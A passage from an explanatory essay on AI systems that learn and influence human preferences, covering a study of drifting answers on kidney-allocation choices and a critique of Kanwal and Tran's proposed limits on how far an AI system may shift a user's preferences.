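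AI models trained on one person's answers had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady in both respects than for those who were steady in both. The gap was 5 points for a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together. Predictions for the unsteady group also got worse as more questions passed since training, with a clear trend in three of four tests. Purely random answers would have been equally hard to predict throughout, so something about these people's choices was probably changing.

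It's harder to say whether an AI system should follow that change. People whose answers were steady tended to rely more and more on the feature they considered most important. They might have been taking shortcuts because they were getting tired, or they might have worked out what they thought. A system should ignore the change if they were tired and follow it if they had worked out their views, but their choices could look identical either way. Keswani and colleagues conclude that designers need to ask people for their reasons as well as their choices. Giving recent answers more weight, as Son and colleagues do, helps if people have changed their minds, but if they are only tired, it gives the most weight to their worst answers.

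The study covered a short period, and larger changes may take years. The participants were not doctors and knew that no real patient depended on their answers. People might answer more consistently, or agonise more, if a life were at stake.

### Limits on how far a system may move someone

Kanwal and Tran would allow AI systems to influence people's preferences within limits. One of their constraints limits how far a person's expected preferences can differ from those they would have under a baseline policy, such as minimal intervention. If Δ(t) is the distance between the two at step t, the system must keep each Δ(t) below a maximum and their sum within a budget.

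This constraint treats holding someone back as a form of influence. In the earlier example, the user would lag by 0.10 without an assistant. An assistant with α = 0.2 adds 0.20 to that lag if it updates slowly and 0.04 if it updates quickly, so a limit of 0.1 on the added lag would forbid the slow assistant and allow the quick one. But the constraint would apply equally if the assistant were holding its user back from a panic.

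Kanwal and Tran present the maximum as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits distance, so a system could move someone the whole permitted distance in a single step. To limit speed, the constraint would have to apply to the change in Δ from one step to the next.

Any fixed budget will eventually rule out all lasting influence, including the kind people want from a good teacher. A tutor who permanently shifts a pupil's preferences by 0.1 uses 10 units of the budget in 100 steps and 100 units in 1,000. Kanwal and Tran allow a different baseline in education, such as a human tutor, but this would remove the problem only if the human tutor had much the same effect.

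Another of their constraints, epistemic integrity, forbids a system from increasing the factual errors behind a person's preferences. This gives an assistant some reason to treat a panic caused by false reports differently from a response to real danger. It wouldn't help with the kidney decisions, where participants saw the same facts each time and differed only in how they weighed them. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure distances between preferences, where to set the limits and which baseline to use.

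They also propose that the less certain a system is about what someone wants, the more it should preserve that person's ability to shape their own future. An assistant that can't tell whether its user has changed their mind about a career could help them try the new one before they resign from the old one. The user then loses little by waiting if the change is real, and avoids giving up a career they still want if it isn't. Some choices can't be tried provisionally, though, such as which patient receives a donated kidney.
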